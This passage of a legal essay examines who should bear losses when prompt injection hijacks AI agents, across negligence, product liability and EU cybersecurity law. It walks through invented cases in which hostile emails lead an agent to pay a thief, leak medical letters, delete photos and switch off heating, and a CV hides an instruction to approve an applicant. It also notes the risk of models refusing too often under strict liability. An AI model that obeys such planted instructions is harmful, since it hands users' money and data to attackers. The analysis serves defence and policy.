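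Abungu's proposal covers only personal injury, so the furniture maker could not use it to recover its money. But foreseeability is easier to show for prompt injection than for the strange accidents that concern Abungu. Although the wording of hostile emails varies, the type of attack is well known. OWASP ranks prompt injection first among the attacks that developers of language model applications should consider, and sellers describe it on their own help pages. If a seller warns customers about an attack to make them responsible for it, the warning is also good evidence that the seller foresaw the attack.

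### Security standards as evidence of care

Critics object that courts have no settled benchmark for a careful AI developer, and Choi largely concedes the point. Programmers have long disagreed about what counts as reasonable software development, and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's AI risk framework acknowledges a "current lack of consensus on robust and verifiable measurement methods".

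Technical standards could supply part of the benchmark. ETSI, a European standards body, has published baseline security requirements for AI systems under the number TS 104 223, and the NCSC's David C lists precautions against prompt injection that align with them. A court could turn these into questions about the furniture maker's agent:

- Did the people who built it know about prompt injection?
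- Did ordinary software restrict what it could do, whatever the model produced?
- Did the developer mark outside text as data, to make attacks harder?
- Did anyone log its inputs, outputs and tool calls, and look into the failures?

The question about logs matters because an attacker will probably need several attempts to refine an attack, and a series of failed tool calls may reveal the attack before it succeeds. OWASP's ranking helps a claimant prove that the defendant should have known about the danger.

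A standard carries the most weight when a legislature or regulator makes it binding, because a violation can then count as negligence in itself. In Choi's view, complying with a voluntary standard is persuasive but not conclusive evidence of care, because a whole industry can fall behind. Hand made this point in 1932, in a case about tugboats that went to sea without radios when few tug companies supplied them.

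Choi suggests that the test courts apply to doctors and lawyers might suit AI developers better. Courts judge these professions by their customary practice and accept that a profession may contain several schools of thought. This test would leave room for experiment while methods are changing fast, and it would still catch obviously unacceptable work. But it could excuse too much in prompt injection cases. If most sellers let agents pay new accounts without confirmation, a court that followed custom would have to accept the practice even where it failed the Hand formula.

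### Whether compliance should guarantee protection

A legislature could go further and create a safe harbour, a rule that protects a firm from negligence claims if it follows a named standard. Since 2018, Ohio has given companies such a defence against some data breach claims.

Small firms like the furniture maker would gain most from such a rule, because a checklist that settles whether they took reasonable care would help them more than a general instruction to be reasonable. Developers would know what to budget for, and both groups would have a reason to adopt the standard before anything went wrong. Trials would also cost less, because the court would only have to decide whether the firm had complied.

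The main argument against a safe harbour is that attackers change their methods faster than committees revise standards. A protected firm has no legal reason to add a cheap new precaution, even after a new technique has succeeded against its product. A baseline also sets one minimum for every kind of AI system, and what is enough for a chatbot may be far too little for an agent with access to a bank account. If the standard did not mention payment limits, the firm in the invented example could leave one out without liability.

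Courts would avoid most of these problems if they presumed that a compliant firm had been careful. A claimant could still win by showing that the firm knew of a specific danger and ignored an inexpensive remedy. The presumption would work best for precautions that an outsider can check. An auditor can confirm that a payment limit works, but has no comparable way to confirm that a model is resistant enough to prompt injection.

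### Ramakrishnan's argument against stricter liability

Most legal scholars who write about AI would prefer some form of strict liability. Ramakrishnan defends negligence instead, arguing mainly that AI models benefit many people who never pay the developer. Under strict liability, the developer would bear all the costs of its activity but collect only part of the benefits, so it would hold back useful features.

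One of Ramakrishnan's examples is a model that answers questions about safe doses of a common medicine. If the developer has to pay damages whenever someone uses an answer to harm themselves, it will make the model refuse far too often. If the developer pays only when giving the answer was unjustified, its interests match society's. Supporters of strict liability reply that governments could subsidise beneficial AI. Ramakrishnan answers that even a heavily subsidised developer would want to switch off any feature that exposed it to claims.

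A duty of reasonable care may also give developers a better incentive than strict liability when a disaster would bankrupt them. Imagine a developer with assets of less than a trillion dollars that can release a model in two ways. Each carries a 1 per cent risk of disaster, but one disaster would cost a trillion dollars and the other five trillion, and the more dangerous release is more profitable. Under strict liability, either disaster would bankrupt the company, so it has no financial reason to choose the safer release. Under negligence, extra precautions might persuade a jury that the company had been careful, and so spare it from liability. Sellers of agents could face a similar choice on a smaller scale, because one prompt injection sent by email can work against thousands of customers at once and a start-up has few assets.

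The argument from benefits is weaker for office agents than for medical advice, because an agent that pays invoices mostly benefits the firm that subscribes to it, and the seller can charge for that benefit. Ramakrishnan also accepts that much of this criticism does not apply to some forms of product liability.

### The cost of proving carelessness

Even with a good case, the furniture maker might not find it worthwhile to sue. The developer holds most of the evidence. Independent experts are scarce, and Ramakrishnan observes that many used to work for the leading AI companies or depend on them for access to models. After *Dittman*, National Law Review's *Lawsuit Alert* predicted that disputes over adequate security would become a "battle of experts". Such a dispute could easily cost more than €20,000.

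Ramakrishnan's remedy is a malfunction doctrine. If a claimant showed that an AI model had behaved in a clearly flawed way, a jury could find for the claimant without further evidence of carelessness. In a stronger version, the developer would have to prove that it had taken care. Courts already draw similar inferences from accidents of a type that negligence ordinarily causes. Ramakrishnan proposes defining a malfunction either as behaviour that would be seriously unlawful if a human did it, or as behaviour that violates a clear safety expectation of users or third parties.

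Neither definition fits the furniture maker's case well. A bookkeeper who pays a false invoice in good faith commits no crime, so the agent's payment would not count as unlawful behaviour. Users expect an agent not to pay thieves, but the seller would cite its warnings.

The doctrine assumes that a malfunction is strong evidence of carelessness, but some prompt injection attacks succeed against careful developers too. If courts inferred carelessness from every successful attack, they would be applying something close to strict liability. They could reasonably infer it when the attack was well known and other products resist it, or when the agent transferred a large sum without any check.

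Liability may also discourage developers from looking for problems, because thorough testing of an agent creates records that claimants can later use against them. Ramakrishnan considers this a serious flaw in any system that relies on lawsuits alone, and wants government bodies or neutral experts to check in advance that developers are investigating and reducing risks. Legislatures could also penalise developers that fail to investigate or disclose the harm they cause.

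### Losses of money alone

The furniture maker's biggest legal problem is that it lost only money. In *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931), accountants carelessly prepared an inaccurate report on a client, and a lender that relied on it lost money. New York's highest court refused to hold the accountants liable for negligence because the lender had no contract or other special relationship with them. American courts still generally follow this rule, and Ramakrishnan warns that it would leave a "remedial black hole" for victims of AI agents. A person defrauded by a carelessly designed sales agent might have no negligence claim against its developer.

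Courts apply the rule partly because financial losses can spread from one business to another without any obvious limit. Choi notes that judges also often expect the parties to allocate such losses by contract. The furniture maker had a contract with the seller, although its terms probably favoured the seller. The contract argument is much less convincing for outsiders, who had no chance to negotiate.

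Choi identifies several exceptions. A minority of courts allow claims if they can limit the class of losses, and data breach cases are another notable exception. In *Dittman*, the employees could claim for purely financial losses because UPMC's duty to them arose independently of any contract. An employee whose bank details leak through a hijacked agent may therefore have a better claim than the firm whose money the agent sends to a thief.

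Ramakrishnan proposes a new duty for developers to take care not to release agents that do what would be fraud or another intentional wrong if a human did it. The article cites a 2023 decision in which New York's highest court allowed a negligent supervision claim against an investment bank whose employee had defrauded an outsider. The claimants said the bank should have known that the employee was a risk. The proposed duty could cover an agent that an attacker induces to send false invoices to other firms. It would probably not cover the furniture maker's agent, because that agent was deceived and did not deceive anyone else. Ramakrishnan's alternative, a duty based on clear safety expectations, would be more likely to cover both if courts adopted it.

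### Colorado's discarded duty

Legislatures can also write a duty of care into statute. Colorado's 2024 AI Act would have required developers and deployers of "high-risk" systems to use reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination, though the duty did not cover security in general. Morrison Foerster's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation* (2026) explains that the duty will never apply because the state replaced the act before it took effect. ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework* attributes the change to criticism that the act's obligations would stifle innovation.

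The replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), relies mainly on disclosure. It covers automated systems that materially influence decisions about people's access to employment, education, housing, financial services, insurance, health care or essential public services. Developers must describe the system's intended uses and known risks to deployers and give them instructions for monitoring it. Deployers must notify the people concerned and, within 30 days of an adverse decision, explain the system's role in it. Those people can correct inaccurate data and ask for a human to reconsider the decision, "to the extent commercially reasonable". Only the attorney general can enforce these requirements, and until 2030 must normally give a company 60 days to correct a violation before acting. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a legal challenge by the AI company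 xAI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026).

The act would not apply to the furniture maker's agent, because paying a supplier is not a decision about a consumer's access to anything. It could apply to a recruitment agent. David C describes a job applicant who hides an instruction in a CV for the model to approve it for interview. That agent's developer would arguably have to list this weakness among the known risks. A rival applicant the agent rejected could ask for human review, but the act creates no new right to sue.

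Colorado's act preserves existing rights and remedies under other state and federal law, and compliance with it is no defence to a breach of any other law. A company could make every disclosure the act requires and still face an ordinary negligence claim for failing to limit the payments its agent can make.

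## The case for strict product liability

When everyone has taken reasonable care and an attack succeeds anyway, negligence law leaves the loss with the victim. Supporters of strict product liability would move it to the company that made the agent. That company sold the agent knowing some attacks would succeed, and it collects a fee from every customer, including the many who are never attacked.

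The company can also spread the cost. Roger Traynor, a judge on California's highest court, made this argument in 1944 in a case about a Coca-Cola bottle that exploded in a waitress's hand. He reasoned that an injury can ruin the victim, but the manufacturer can insure against it and pass the cost on to all its customers. Suppose, with invented figures, that an agent has 100,000 subscribers and that attackers steal €20,000 from each of 50 of them every year. Compensating all 50 would cost €1 million a year, or €10 per subscriber, which the furniture maker would hardly notice.

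Strict liability should also lead to safer agents. Suppose an experimental research project costing €300,000 a year would halve the number of thefts. A court would probably not find a developer negligent for declining to fund it, so the developer saves nothing under negligence law by going ahead, whereas under strict liability it saves €500,000 a year in compensation. Courts also do not need to work out which precautions were reasonable, because the developer, which knows most about the model, has a financial reason to find them itself.

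These arguments assume that the seller pays for every successful attack, but product liability law makes sellers pay only for harm caused by a defect. How well the arguments hold therefore depends largely on which hijacked agents count as defective and which losses the law covers.

### Software as a product in EU law

The European Union has accepted the general argument. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) says in its recitals, the explanatory notes before its articles, that liability without fault is the only adequate way to share the risks of modern technology fairly. The directive replaces a 1985 law that never mentioned software. It covers software whether customers install it or use it over the internet, names AI systems, and treats their developers as manufacturers. It therefore probably covers an office assistant that runs entirely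 on a website, even though the Cyber Resilience Act probably does not.

If a company builds an agent on another developer's model and the model is defective, the victim can claim the full amount from either company. The model's developer is not liable if it proves that the fault lay in the agent's design, for example because the builder gave the model tools that were too powerful. When the manufacturer is outside the EU, the victim can also sue its importer or authorised representative in the EU.

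Pure services fall outside the directive, and the exact boundary between online software and a service is still unclear. In *Liability for Defective Software Under the New EU Product Liability Regime* (2026), the European Law Institute, a non-profit body that analyses and drafts European legislation, proposes a test based on who is using the software. It compares a car owner, who uses a product, with a taxi passenger, who buys a service. Under this test, a court would ask who chose the software, who decided when to run it, who gave it instructions and who checked the results. The institute concludes that a chatbot offered to consumers is a product.

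An agent that acts only when its user instructs it is in much the same position as a chatbot. One that runs continuously and decides when to act seems a little more like the taxi. Its provider might still be liable as a manufacturer that develops software for its own use, but the EU's Court of Justice would have to settle that too.

Agents already on the market stay under the 1985 rules, but perhaps not for long, because the new directive treats a substantially modified product as a new one. A modification can be substantial if it changes the product's purpose or performance in an unforeseen way and raises the level of risk. Giving an existing chatbot the power to make payments could qualify, but replacing its model with one that resists attacks better probably would not.

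### What the public is entitled to expect

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts consider all the circumstances, including the product's design, its foreseeable use and the other products it will foreseeably connect to. A cybersecurity vulnerability can make a product defective, for instance when the product fails to meet legal security requirements.

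A seller would argue that developers' open admission of the weakness lowers the level of safety the public is entitled to expect. On this view, an AI agent is not defective merely because it can be fooled, just as a kitchen knife is not defective merely because it can cut fingers. The European Law Institute gives this argument some support, observing that errors are a constant and largely unavoidable feature of software and that the standard is not absolute safety. Courts must also consider how the manufacturer presented the product, and a company that calls its agent experimental has promised little about its safety.

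A claimant would reply that people may be entitled to expect more safety than they do. If every carmaker announced that its brakes sometimes failed, drivers would still be entitled to brakes that worked. The legislators wrote that the public may legitimately expect software to be designed to prevent hazardous behaviour, and that a manufacturer whose product can develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm it causes. They also expect more safety from especially dangerous products, such as life-sustaining medical devices. Izquierdo Grau's *The Development Risks Defence in the Digital Age* considers the public's safety expectations of AI products particularly high because of the risks to safety and life.

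Recital 31 strengthens the claimant's case because, under it, a warning cannot make an otherwise defective product safe, and a manufacturer cannot avoid liability simply by listing every conceivable side effect. A help page that advises users to keep an agent away from their bank accounts would therefore not protect the seller on its own. Foreseeable use also includes some misuse, such as a lapse of concentration, which probably covers a user who approves the fortieth request of the day without reading it. The seller also cannot rely on terms that make the user responsible for whatever the agent does, because no contract can limit liability to the injured person under the directive.

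Warnings still have some effect, because they are part of the product's presentation and a court may reduce the compensation of a victim who carelessly ignored them.

A court can more easily reconcile the seller's argument with the claimant's if it separates the model from the software around it. After years of public warnings, people are probably not entitled to expect a model that nobody can fool, but the same warnings give them more reason to expect the manufacturer to plan for successful attacks. A company that knows its model will sometimes follow an attacker's instructions can make the agent ask for confirmation before it deletes an archive. On this view, an agent is not defective merely because an attacker can trick it into writing a silly email draft, but it probably is defective if it lets the attacker delete twenty years of photographs with no confirmation and no backup.

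The existence of a better product does not by itself make another one defective, so a claimant must show more than a competitor's lower attack success rate. Lawyers also disagree about whether courts may weigh a product's risks against its benefits, and the European Law Institute expects that dispute to last until the Court of Justice resolves it. Until then, national courts will apply the test for defectiveness case by case and may reach different answers. One judgment could still have wide effects, because a court may treat a product as defective if it belongs to the same series as one already proved defective, and thousands of customers may be using identical copies of an agent.

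### The defence for undiscoverable defects

A manufacturer escapes liability if it proves that scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. Izquierdo Grau traces this defence to thalidomide, a drug sold in Germany from 1957 and prescribed to pregnant women for nausea. About 4,000 babies were born with malformations. European governments then disagreed about whether manufacturers should pay for dangers that no one could have discovered at the time. The 1985 law allowed the defence but let each country exclude it.

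The development risk defence depends on the most advanced knowledge accessible to anyone, regardless of what the particular company knew. Prompt injection has had a name since 2022, so no developer can plausibly claim that the general weakness was undiscoverable. It would have to argue that the defect was the specific attack, whose exact wording nobody could have predicted.

The Cyber Resilience Act raises the same question of what counts as one vulnerability, but there the developer's interests are reversed. A developer may never have to report prompt injection under the act if all of it counts as a single vulnerability, but loses its defence under the directive if all of it counts as the defect.

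The developer should lose this argument. The agent is unsafe because it sometimes follows strangers' instructions and can do serious harm when it does, and everyone in the industry knows both facts. Izquierdo Grau reasons similarly about the unpredictability of AI, treating it as a built-in risk and therefore a known one. The defence covers defects that nobody could find, so it does not protect the developer from liability for prompt injection, a known defect that nobody can fully repair.

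The defence might cover a wholly new class of attack, such as one that used a channel nobody had thought of. But the protection would not last, because a developer that keeps control of its model has to take account of new knowledge as it appears. Member states may also remove the defence for particular categories of product.

The attacker's crime does not excuse the developer either. The employees in *Dittman* had to go to Pennsylvania's highest court to establish that a hacker's crime did not defeat their negligence claim. EU legislators settled the equivalent question in advance by providing that a manufacturer's liability to the victim stays the same when a third party exploits a vulnerability that makes the product defective.

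### Updates and proof

Until now, European courts have judged a product as it was when it went on the market. The law firm analysis *Product Risks Today* (Freshfields, 2026) explains that under the new directive, a manufacturer's responsibility may continue for as long as it can issue updates. The manufacturer is liable for defects that an update introduces and for defects that it could have prevented by supplying a security update. A developer that runs the model on its own servers keeps control of it, so its responsibility may continue for as long as the model is in use.

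Suppose such a developer finishes training a more resistant model in March but leaves customers on its cheapest plan with the old one until September. In June an attacker hijacks one of their agents. The better model does not alone prove that the old one was defective, but the developer would have to explain why those customers did not need it. Freshfields also reports that, in the European Commission's guidance on the Cyber Resilience Act, cost and commercial strategy alone do not justify leaving a known vulnerability unaddressed. The guidance does not cover product liability, but a court could find it persuasive. If no available model resists the attack, the developer has no update to supply, and the claimant has to show that the agent's design was defective.

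The claimant must normally prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but several rules make this easier than proving carelessness. Once a claim is plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, and if the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. It also presumes a defect if the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of damage the claimant suffered. *The New EU Product Liability Reform* (Michot and Kristensen, 2026) counts the requirements of the EU's AI Act and Cyber Resilience Act among these safety rules.

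An obvious malfunction also creates a presumption of defect. The legislators' example is an exploding glass bottle. The European Law Institute notes that this presumption requires some idea of what the product should never do. If an owner asks an agent to summarize email and it deletes the owner's photographs, few people would doubt that it has malfunctioned. It is less obvious that an agent has malfunctioned if it pays a thief who looks like a regular supplier.

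Finally, if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant only has to show that a defect is likely and does not have to explain how the AI works. The company can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

### One hijacked agent and four losses

Suppose a retired teacher has a personal agent that reads her email, manages her savings, organises her files and controls her heating. While she is away one January, the agent opens a hostile email and follows the instructions in it. It transfers €30,000 of her savings to a thief, sends her medical letters to a stranger, deletes her family photographs and turns off the heating. The pipes freeze and burst, and the water ruins her kitchen. Assume that a court finds the agent defective.

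She cannot recover the savings. The directive compensates damage to property, but the European Law Institute explains that a reduction in someone's financial assets is a pure economic loss, which the directive does not cover.

She gets nothing for the leaked letters either, because the directive covers the destruction or corruption of private data but not its disclosure. She might claim for medically recognised damage to her psychological health if the leak caused it, but not for ordinary distress. She may have a separate claim under data protection law.

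The photographs are covered, so if a specialist recovers most of them for €1,000, the manufacturer has to pay the bill. Michot and Kristensen point out that any compensation for distress over the photographs that cannot be recovered depends on national law. She would lose her claim for the photographs if she used the archive partly for work, and she would have no material loss if she could restore it from a free backup.

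The kitchen, which costs €12,000 to repair, is covered too. She could claim even if she sometimes worked at the kitchen table, because the directive excludes only property used exclusively for professional purposes.

Leaving aside the leak, she has lost €43,000 and can recover €13,000 under the directive. The line between covered and uncovered losses can also look arbitrary. If the agent had deleted the only copy of the key to a cryptocurrency wallet, she could arguably claim the money inside as a loss resulting from destroyed data, but she cannot claim the same money if the agent sends it to a thief.

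The furniture maker would get nothing, because it is a company and only natural persons can claim under the directive. A sole trader could sue but could not recover stolen money or deleted business records.

The directive therefore does not cover much of the harm that prompt injection causes, because by itself it compensates neither stolen money nor leaked information. This also weakens the argument about incentives. If developers must pay for a flooded kitchen but not for stolen savings, they have more reason to secure an agent's access to a thermostat than its access to a bank account.

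The legislators had reasons for these limits. They excluded data used for professional purposes, for example, to avoid an excessive number of lawsuits, and one successful attack on a popular agent could produce thousands. They also let victims seek compensation in other ways, such as through contract or negligence claims. But the European Commission has withdrawn a companion proposal, the AI Liability Directive, which would have made evidence easier to obtain in negligence claims. The product liability directive stops member states from adopting stricter rules on matters within its scope, but they could arguably still create strict liability for stolen money, since that is outside its scope.

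### American tests for a defective design

Traditional American product liability is no more generous to victims who have lost only money. Whether it covered software was also long unclear, because the American Law Institute's Restatements, the standard summaries of the law, describe products as tangible. The European Law Institute reports that American courts no longer rule software out. In one recent case, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube liable for the defective or negligent design of their platforms.

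States use two main tests for a defective design. Under the consumer-expectations test, a product is defective if it is more dangerous than an ordinary consumer would expect. Publicity about prompt injection helps sellers more under this test than under the European one, which is based on the safety consumers are entitled to expect rather than on what they know. But most buyers have probably never read a warning about prompt injection. Some courts also avoid the consumer-expectations test for complicated products. California's highest court ruled in 1994 that it applies only where people can judge a product's safety from everyday experience. Most people know that an agent should not send their savings to a thief, but they don't know how well a model can resist deception.

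Under the risk-utility test, the court weighs the danger of a design against its usefulness and the cost of making it safer. The Third Restatement, published in 1998, adopted this test and requires the claimant to identify a reasonable alternative design that would have reduced the danger. Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* describes the result as closer to negligence than to strict liability, and adds that courts often treat the Restatement almost as a statute. The European Law Institute considers the Third Restatement less influential, because most states still follow the Second. But many states require an alternative design without adopting the rest of the Third Restatement.

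The most promising alternative design is an agent with narrower permissions, since nobody can offer a court a model that is immune to prompt injection. Such limits are feasible, because OpenAI's Lockdown Mode and Anthropic's lists of approved sites are already available as options. As in negligence, causation is also easier to prove if the proposed alternative is narrower permissions than if it is a better-trained model.

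The seller would reply that an agent that cannot pay bills is a different product. A court would not accept a bicycle as a safer alternative design for a motorcycle. This reply works against an alternative design that cannot make payments at all. It is much weaker against one that pays known suppliers automatically and asks the user to confirm each new account, because that agent still does nearly everything its buyers want.

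A court would then weigh the burden of those confirmations against the thefts they prevent, much as it does under the Hand formula. Strict liability would still help the claimant somewhat, because the court judges the agent rather than the developer's conduct and does not ask what the developer's engineers knew or discussed. But a developer whose agent already has every reasonable limit would usually win, and the victim would bear the remaining risk, as in negligence.

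### Where American reform stands

The American Law Institute's *ALI Launches Principles of the Law, Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence* (2024) announced a project to write principles for AI, led by Mark Geistfeld, a law professor at New York University. According to its project page, *Principles of the Law, Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, the project will build on existing tort law, and its participants include Ramakrishnan, whose article defends negligence. In June 2026, the project's advisers discussed a second preliminary draft, which also deals with the line between products and services. The finished principles will not bind courts, though judges often follow the institute's work.

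Congress could change the law faster. The *AI LEAD Act*, a U.S. Senate bill by Democrat Dick Durbin and Republican Josh Hawley, would classify AI systems as products under federal law. A developer would be strictly liable for a defective and unreasonably dangerous system even if the developer had taken "all possible care". A claimant who alleged a careless design would have to prove that a reasonable alternative design existed, unless the design was manifestly unreasonable. The bill leaves unclear whether strict liability claims would also require proof of an alternative design.

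The bill would fill the largest gap in the European directive, because its definition of harm includes financial injury. It would also ban contract terms that waive users' rights or unreasonably limit liability. An American furniture maker might still have trouble suing under it, because although the definition of a claimant includes companies, the section that creates the right to sue mentions only attorneys general, individuals and classes of individuals.

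The bill has been with the Senate Judiciary Committee since September 2025, according to PolicySoup's *S. 2937 (119th) Bill Overview*. It will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the current term ends in early January 2027.

Other proposals have followed. The Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* (2026) is a model bill for state legislatures that would treat the most advanced AI models as products and let victims recover their full loss from any liable company in the supply chain. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) reports that Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act would make it easier for outsiders to sue AI developers. That could help people like the timber supplier. *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) describes a bill by Hawley and the Democratic senator Chris Murphy that would make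 the developers and operators of agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking incidents.

### Whether strict liability would deter useful products

Critics object that developers would respond to strict liability by withdrawing useful features or raising prices. Ramakrishnan's version of this objection concerns benefits that developers cannot charge for, but sellers of ordinary office agents could object for other reasons. Spreading losses works well for a company with 100,000 subscribers, but a start-up might have only 500. If a single hostile email worked against 50 of them, compensating each for €20,000 would cost €2,000 per subscriber, and the company would probably go bankrupt. The European directive forbids member states to cap a manufacturer's liability, so the law would not limit what the start-up owed.

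Spreading losses can also be unfair to careful customers. In the example of the €10 surcharge, a student who uses the agent to compare laptop prices pays as much as a firm that connects it to a bank account, so the student helps pay for a risk that other people create.

Supporters can reasonably answer the complaint about unfairness by noting that the seller could charge more for permission to make payments than for permission to read web pages. Customers would then see from the prices how much each permission adds to expected losses from theft, and some would decide that they did not need the agent to pay their bills. A feature is probably not worth having if customers will not pay a price that covers the harm it does, though critics might still count its absence as a loss.

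*Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*, an announcement from Senator Hawley's office, says the AI LEAD Act would hold companies accountable "without stifling innovation", but offers little evidence for this. The EU's legislators expect their directive to encourage the use of new technology, because customers will have the same protection whatever they buy and companies will know the rules. They also made a concession to small software companies. A larger manufacturer that builds a small company's software into its product can agree not to recover the cost of claims from that company, though the victim can still sue either of them.

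Existing law is also milder than critics sometimes suggest, because a manufacturer pays only when its product is defective. A developer that limits what a hijacked agent can do may owe nothing for the few attacks that still succeed. But that would weaken the case for strict liability, because the furniture maker would still bear its own loss and the developer would have no more reason to fund the €300,000 research project than under negligence.

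## The case for allowing agents only within enforced limits

Under disclosure, negligence law and product liability, the furniture maker's agent may still be able to pay the thief. The law determines only afterwards who bears the loss, and often it is the furniture maker. Supporters of enforced limits want the law to apply earlier. They argue that since nobody can make a model that always resists deception, the law should limit what a deceived model can reach and ban some uses altogether.

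The idea of allowing agents only within enforced limits comes from security engineering. David C's warning against using language models where the remaining risk is intolerable is one example. A designer who follows this warning first considers the damage a successful attack would do. An attacker who fools an agent that sorts mail into folders gains very little, but one who fools an agent with the firm's bank credentials may be able to empty the account.

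David C's post also cites a rule of thumb from an online exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that when a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. A firm would not let a stranger who emails it operate its payment system, so an agent that has just read a stranger's email should not operate it either. The furniture maker's agent could still read invoices, match them to orders and prepare payments, but someone else would have to release the money.

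Applied strictly, this rule would stop the agent from paying whatever is due, which is the service the firm bought. A legislature could choose a milder version that lets the agent pay bills within limits that ordinary software enforces.

Limits would also protect people whom liability law often leaves uncompensated, such as the furniture maker and its timber supplier, without anyone having to prove anything in court. Inspectors could test a limit by ordering a payment to an unapproved account and checking whether the software blocks it.

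### The ban on known exploitable vulnerabilities

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) already contains a version of this approach. From 11 December 2027, manufacturers may sell software products only if the products meet a list of essential requirements, including that they come to market "without known exploitable vulnerabilities". The Act defines a vulnerability as exploitable if an adversary could use it effectively under practical operating conditions.

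Prompt injection seems to fit that description. A March 2026 draft of the European Commission's *Commission guidance on the application of Regulation (EU) 2024/2847 (Cyber Resilience Act)* (2026) treats a manufacturer as knowing of a vulnerability if it appears in a public database, a researcher reports it privately, the manufacturer's own tests find it or reliable media cover it prominently. Developers publish the success rates of attacks on their own agents, so they can hardly claim not to know. Read literally, the requirement would stop anyone from launching a new agent that reads strangers' text.

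The requirement works best for flaws that a product either has or lacks, such as SQL injection. Training a model against prompt injection lowers the odds of a successful attack but never removes the vulnerability.

A regulator could set a success rate below which it treats the weakness as no longer exploitable in practice, but that threshold would have to reflect how many attempts an attacker can make and how much the attacker would gain from one success. If each attempt has a 0.3 per cent chance of success and the attempts are independent, an attacker who makes 1,000 of them has about a 95 per cent chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.997¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95). If each attempt has a 0.03 per cent chance, the figure is still about 26 per cent. Real attempts are not independent, since copies of an email that failed will mostly fail too, but an attacker can vary the wording.

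The act leaves some room for judgement, because the requirement holds only "where applicable" and is based on the manufacturer's own risk assessment. Freshfields explains that under the Commission's final guidance, a manufacturer that discovers a vulnerability shortly before launch can weigh its severity against a genuine reason to fix it slightly later. This helps when a fix is expected, but the seller of an agent has to decide whether to sell a product whose vulnerability may never be fixed.

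Other requirements on the same list suit prompt injection better, because manufacturers can meet them without a complete fix. Products must have a secure default configuration and a limited attack surface, meaning few openings for an attacker. They must protect commands against manipulation that the user has not authorised, and their design must reduce the impact of an incident. A cap on payments, for example, reduces the impact even though the model is still as easy to fool.

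### How much remaining risk the Commission accepts

The European Commission approved the content of its final guidance on the Cyber Resilience Act on 27 July 2026. Formal adoption was to follow once all the language versions were ready, according to *European Commission guidance on the CRA*, a page on cyberresilienceact.eu, an independent guide to the act. The guidance is not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the act authoritatively, but the national authorities that enforce the act will refer to it.

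The European Commission accepts that nobody can eliminate cybersecurity risk entirely, but it does not let manufacturers decide for themselves how much risk to leave. It explains in the March draft that in ordinary risk management, an organisation compares the remaining risk with its own objectives and appetite for risk. Under the act, by contrast, a manufacturer may put a product on the market only if the residual risks "have been sufficiently addressed" to meet the essential requirements, given the product's intended purpose and reasonably foreseeable use.

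The final text keeps this approach. According to *The new CRA guidance in practice* (2026), by the security consultancy Schutzwerk, a manufacturer cannot show that it has dealt with a risk adequately by citing only cost, commercial strategy or internal risk tolerance. If the available measures fall short, the manufacturer may have to change the product's design, functions or intended purpose, according to the law firm Orrick. For example, a company selling an office assistant might have to let it pay only accounts that a person has confirmed.

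The draft allows manufacturers to define a product's purpose more narrowly, for example by writing in the manual that customers must not connect the agent to a bank account. But they must also plan for reasonably foreseeable use, which includes whatever people are likely to do despite the manual. A company that advertises an agent for handling invoices can foresee that some customers will let it make payments. Schutzwerk similarly notes that telling customers to operate a product "in trusted networks only" does not replace authentication on its controls.

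In the draft, the Commission also says manufacturers cannot transfer cybersecurity risk or responsibility to users under the act. Terms of service that make the user responsible for everything an agent does would therefore not help the agent's manufacturer meet the design requirements.

The phrase "sufficiently addressed" sets no numerical threshold. Technical standards may eventually make it more precise, because a product that meets an officially recognised standard is presumed to comply. According to cyberresilienceact.eu, around 41 standards are in preparation, with deadlines running to October 2027. A standard for agents that can make payments would be a sensible place to set limits, since a committee can revise a standard more easily than a legislature can amend an act.

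Until then, most manufacturers will assess their own products. The act reserves stricter assessment for listed categories, which include browsers, password managers and general-purpose virtual assistants for the home. Office agents are not listed, so an AI browser will probably face closer scrutiny than an office assistant with access to a company's bank account.

### Agents that run only on a website

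These design requirements and the act's reporting duty probably do not apply to an assistant that runs entirely on a website. The act regulates products that customers run themselves, while the EU regulates cloud services through another law, the NIS 2 Directive. That directive requires medium-sized and larger cloud providers to manage the risks to their networks and systems, but it does not set design requirements for each product they offer.

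A developer's own model counts as part of its desktop agent, but a model that a start-up licenses for its desktop agent probably does not, because the model's developer offers it as a service to many customers. Under the draft guidance, the start-up must treat the model much like a bought-in component, assess its risks, and deal with them in its own product. Since the start-up usually cannot retrain the model, its main remaining option is to limit what the agent can do.

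The exclusion of websites gives companies an incentive to move their agents from apps to websites. They would avoid the design requirements, even though the agents would still read the same emails and pay from the same bank accounts. A law about agents' powers would have to apply wherever the software runs, as the product liability directive largely does.

### High-risk systems under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act covers AI systems whether or not anyone installs them, but its strictest duties apply only to uses classed as high-risk. Article 9 requires the provider, the company that develops such a system and puts it on the market, to manage the system's risks throughout its life. The provider must first eliminate or reduce risks through design, as far as technically feasible. It must then control the risks it cannot eliminate, and give deployers information and, where appropriate, training.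 The remaining risk must be acceptable, both for each hazard and overall.

Article 9 puts design ahead of warnings, but it does not define "acceptable". A provider could argue that a 0.3 per cent attack success rate is acceptable in a system that suggests training courses, while a regulator could consider the same rate unacceptable in a system that controls a power station.

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of cybersecurity and to resist attempts by outsiders to alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting vulnerabilities. Where appropriate, providers must take measures against inputs designed to make a model err. The article does not name prompt injection, but a CV with a hidden instruction to approve the applicant is such an input. The repeated "appropriate" suggests that a system can comply even if a few attacks still succeed.

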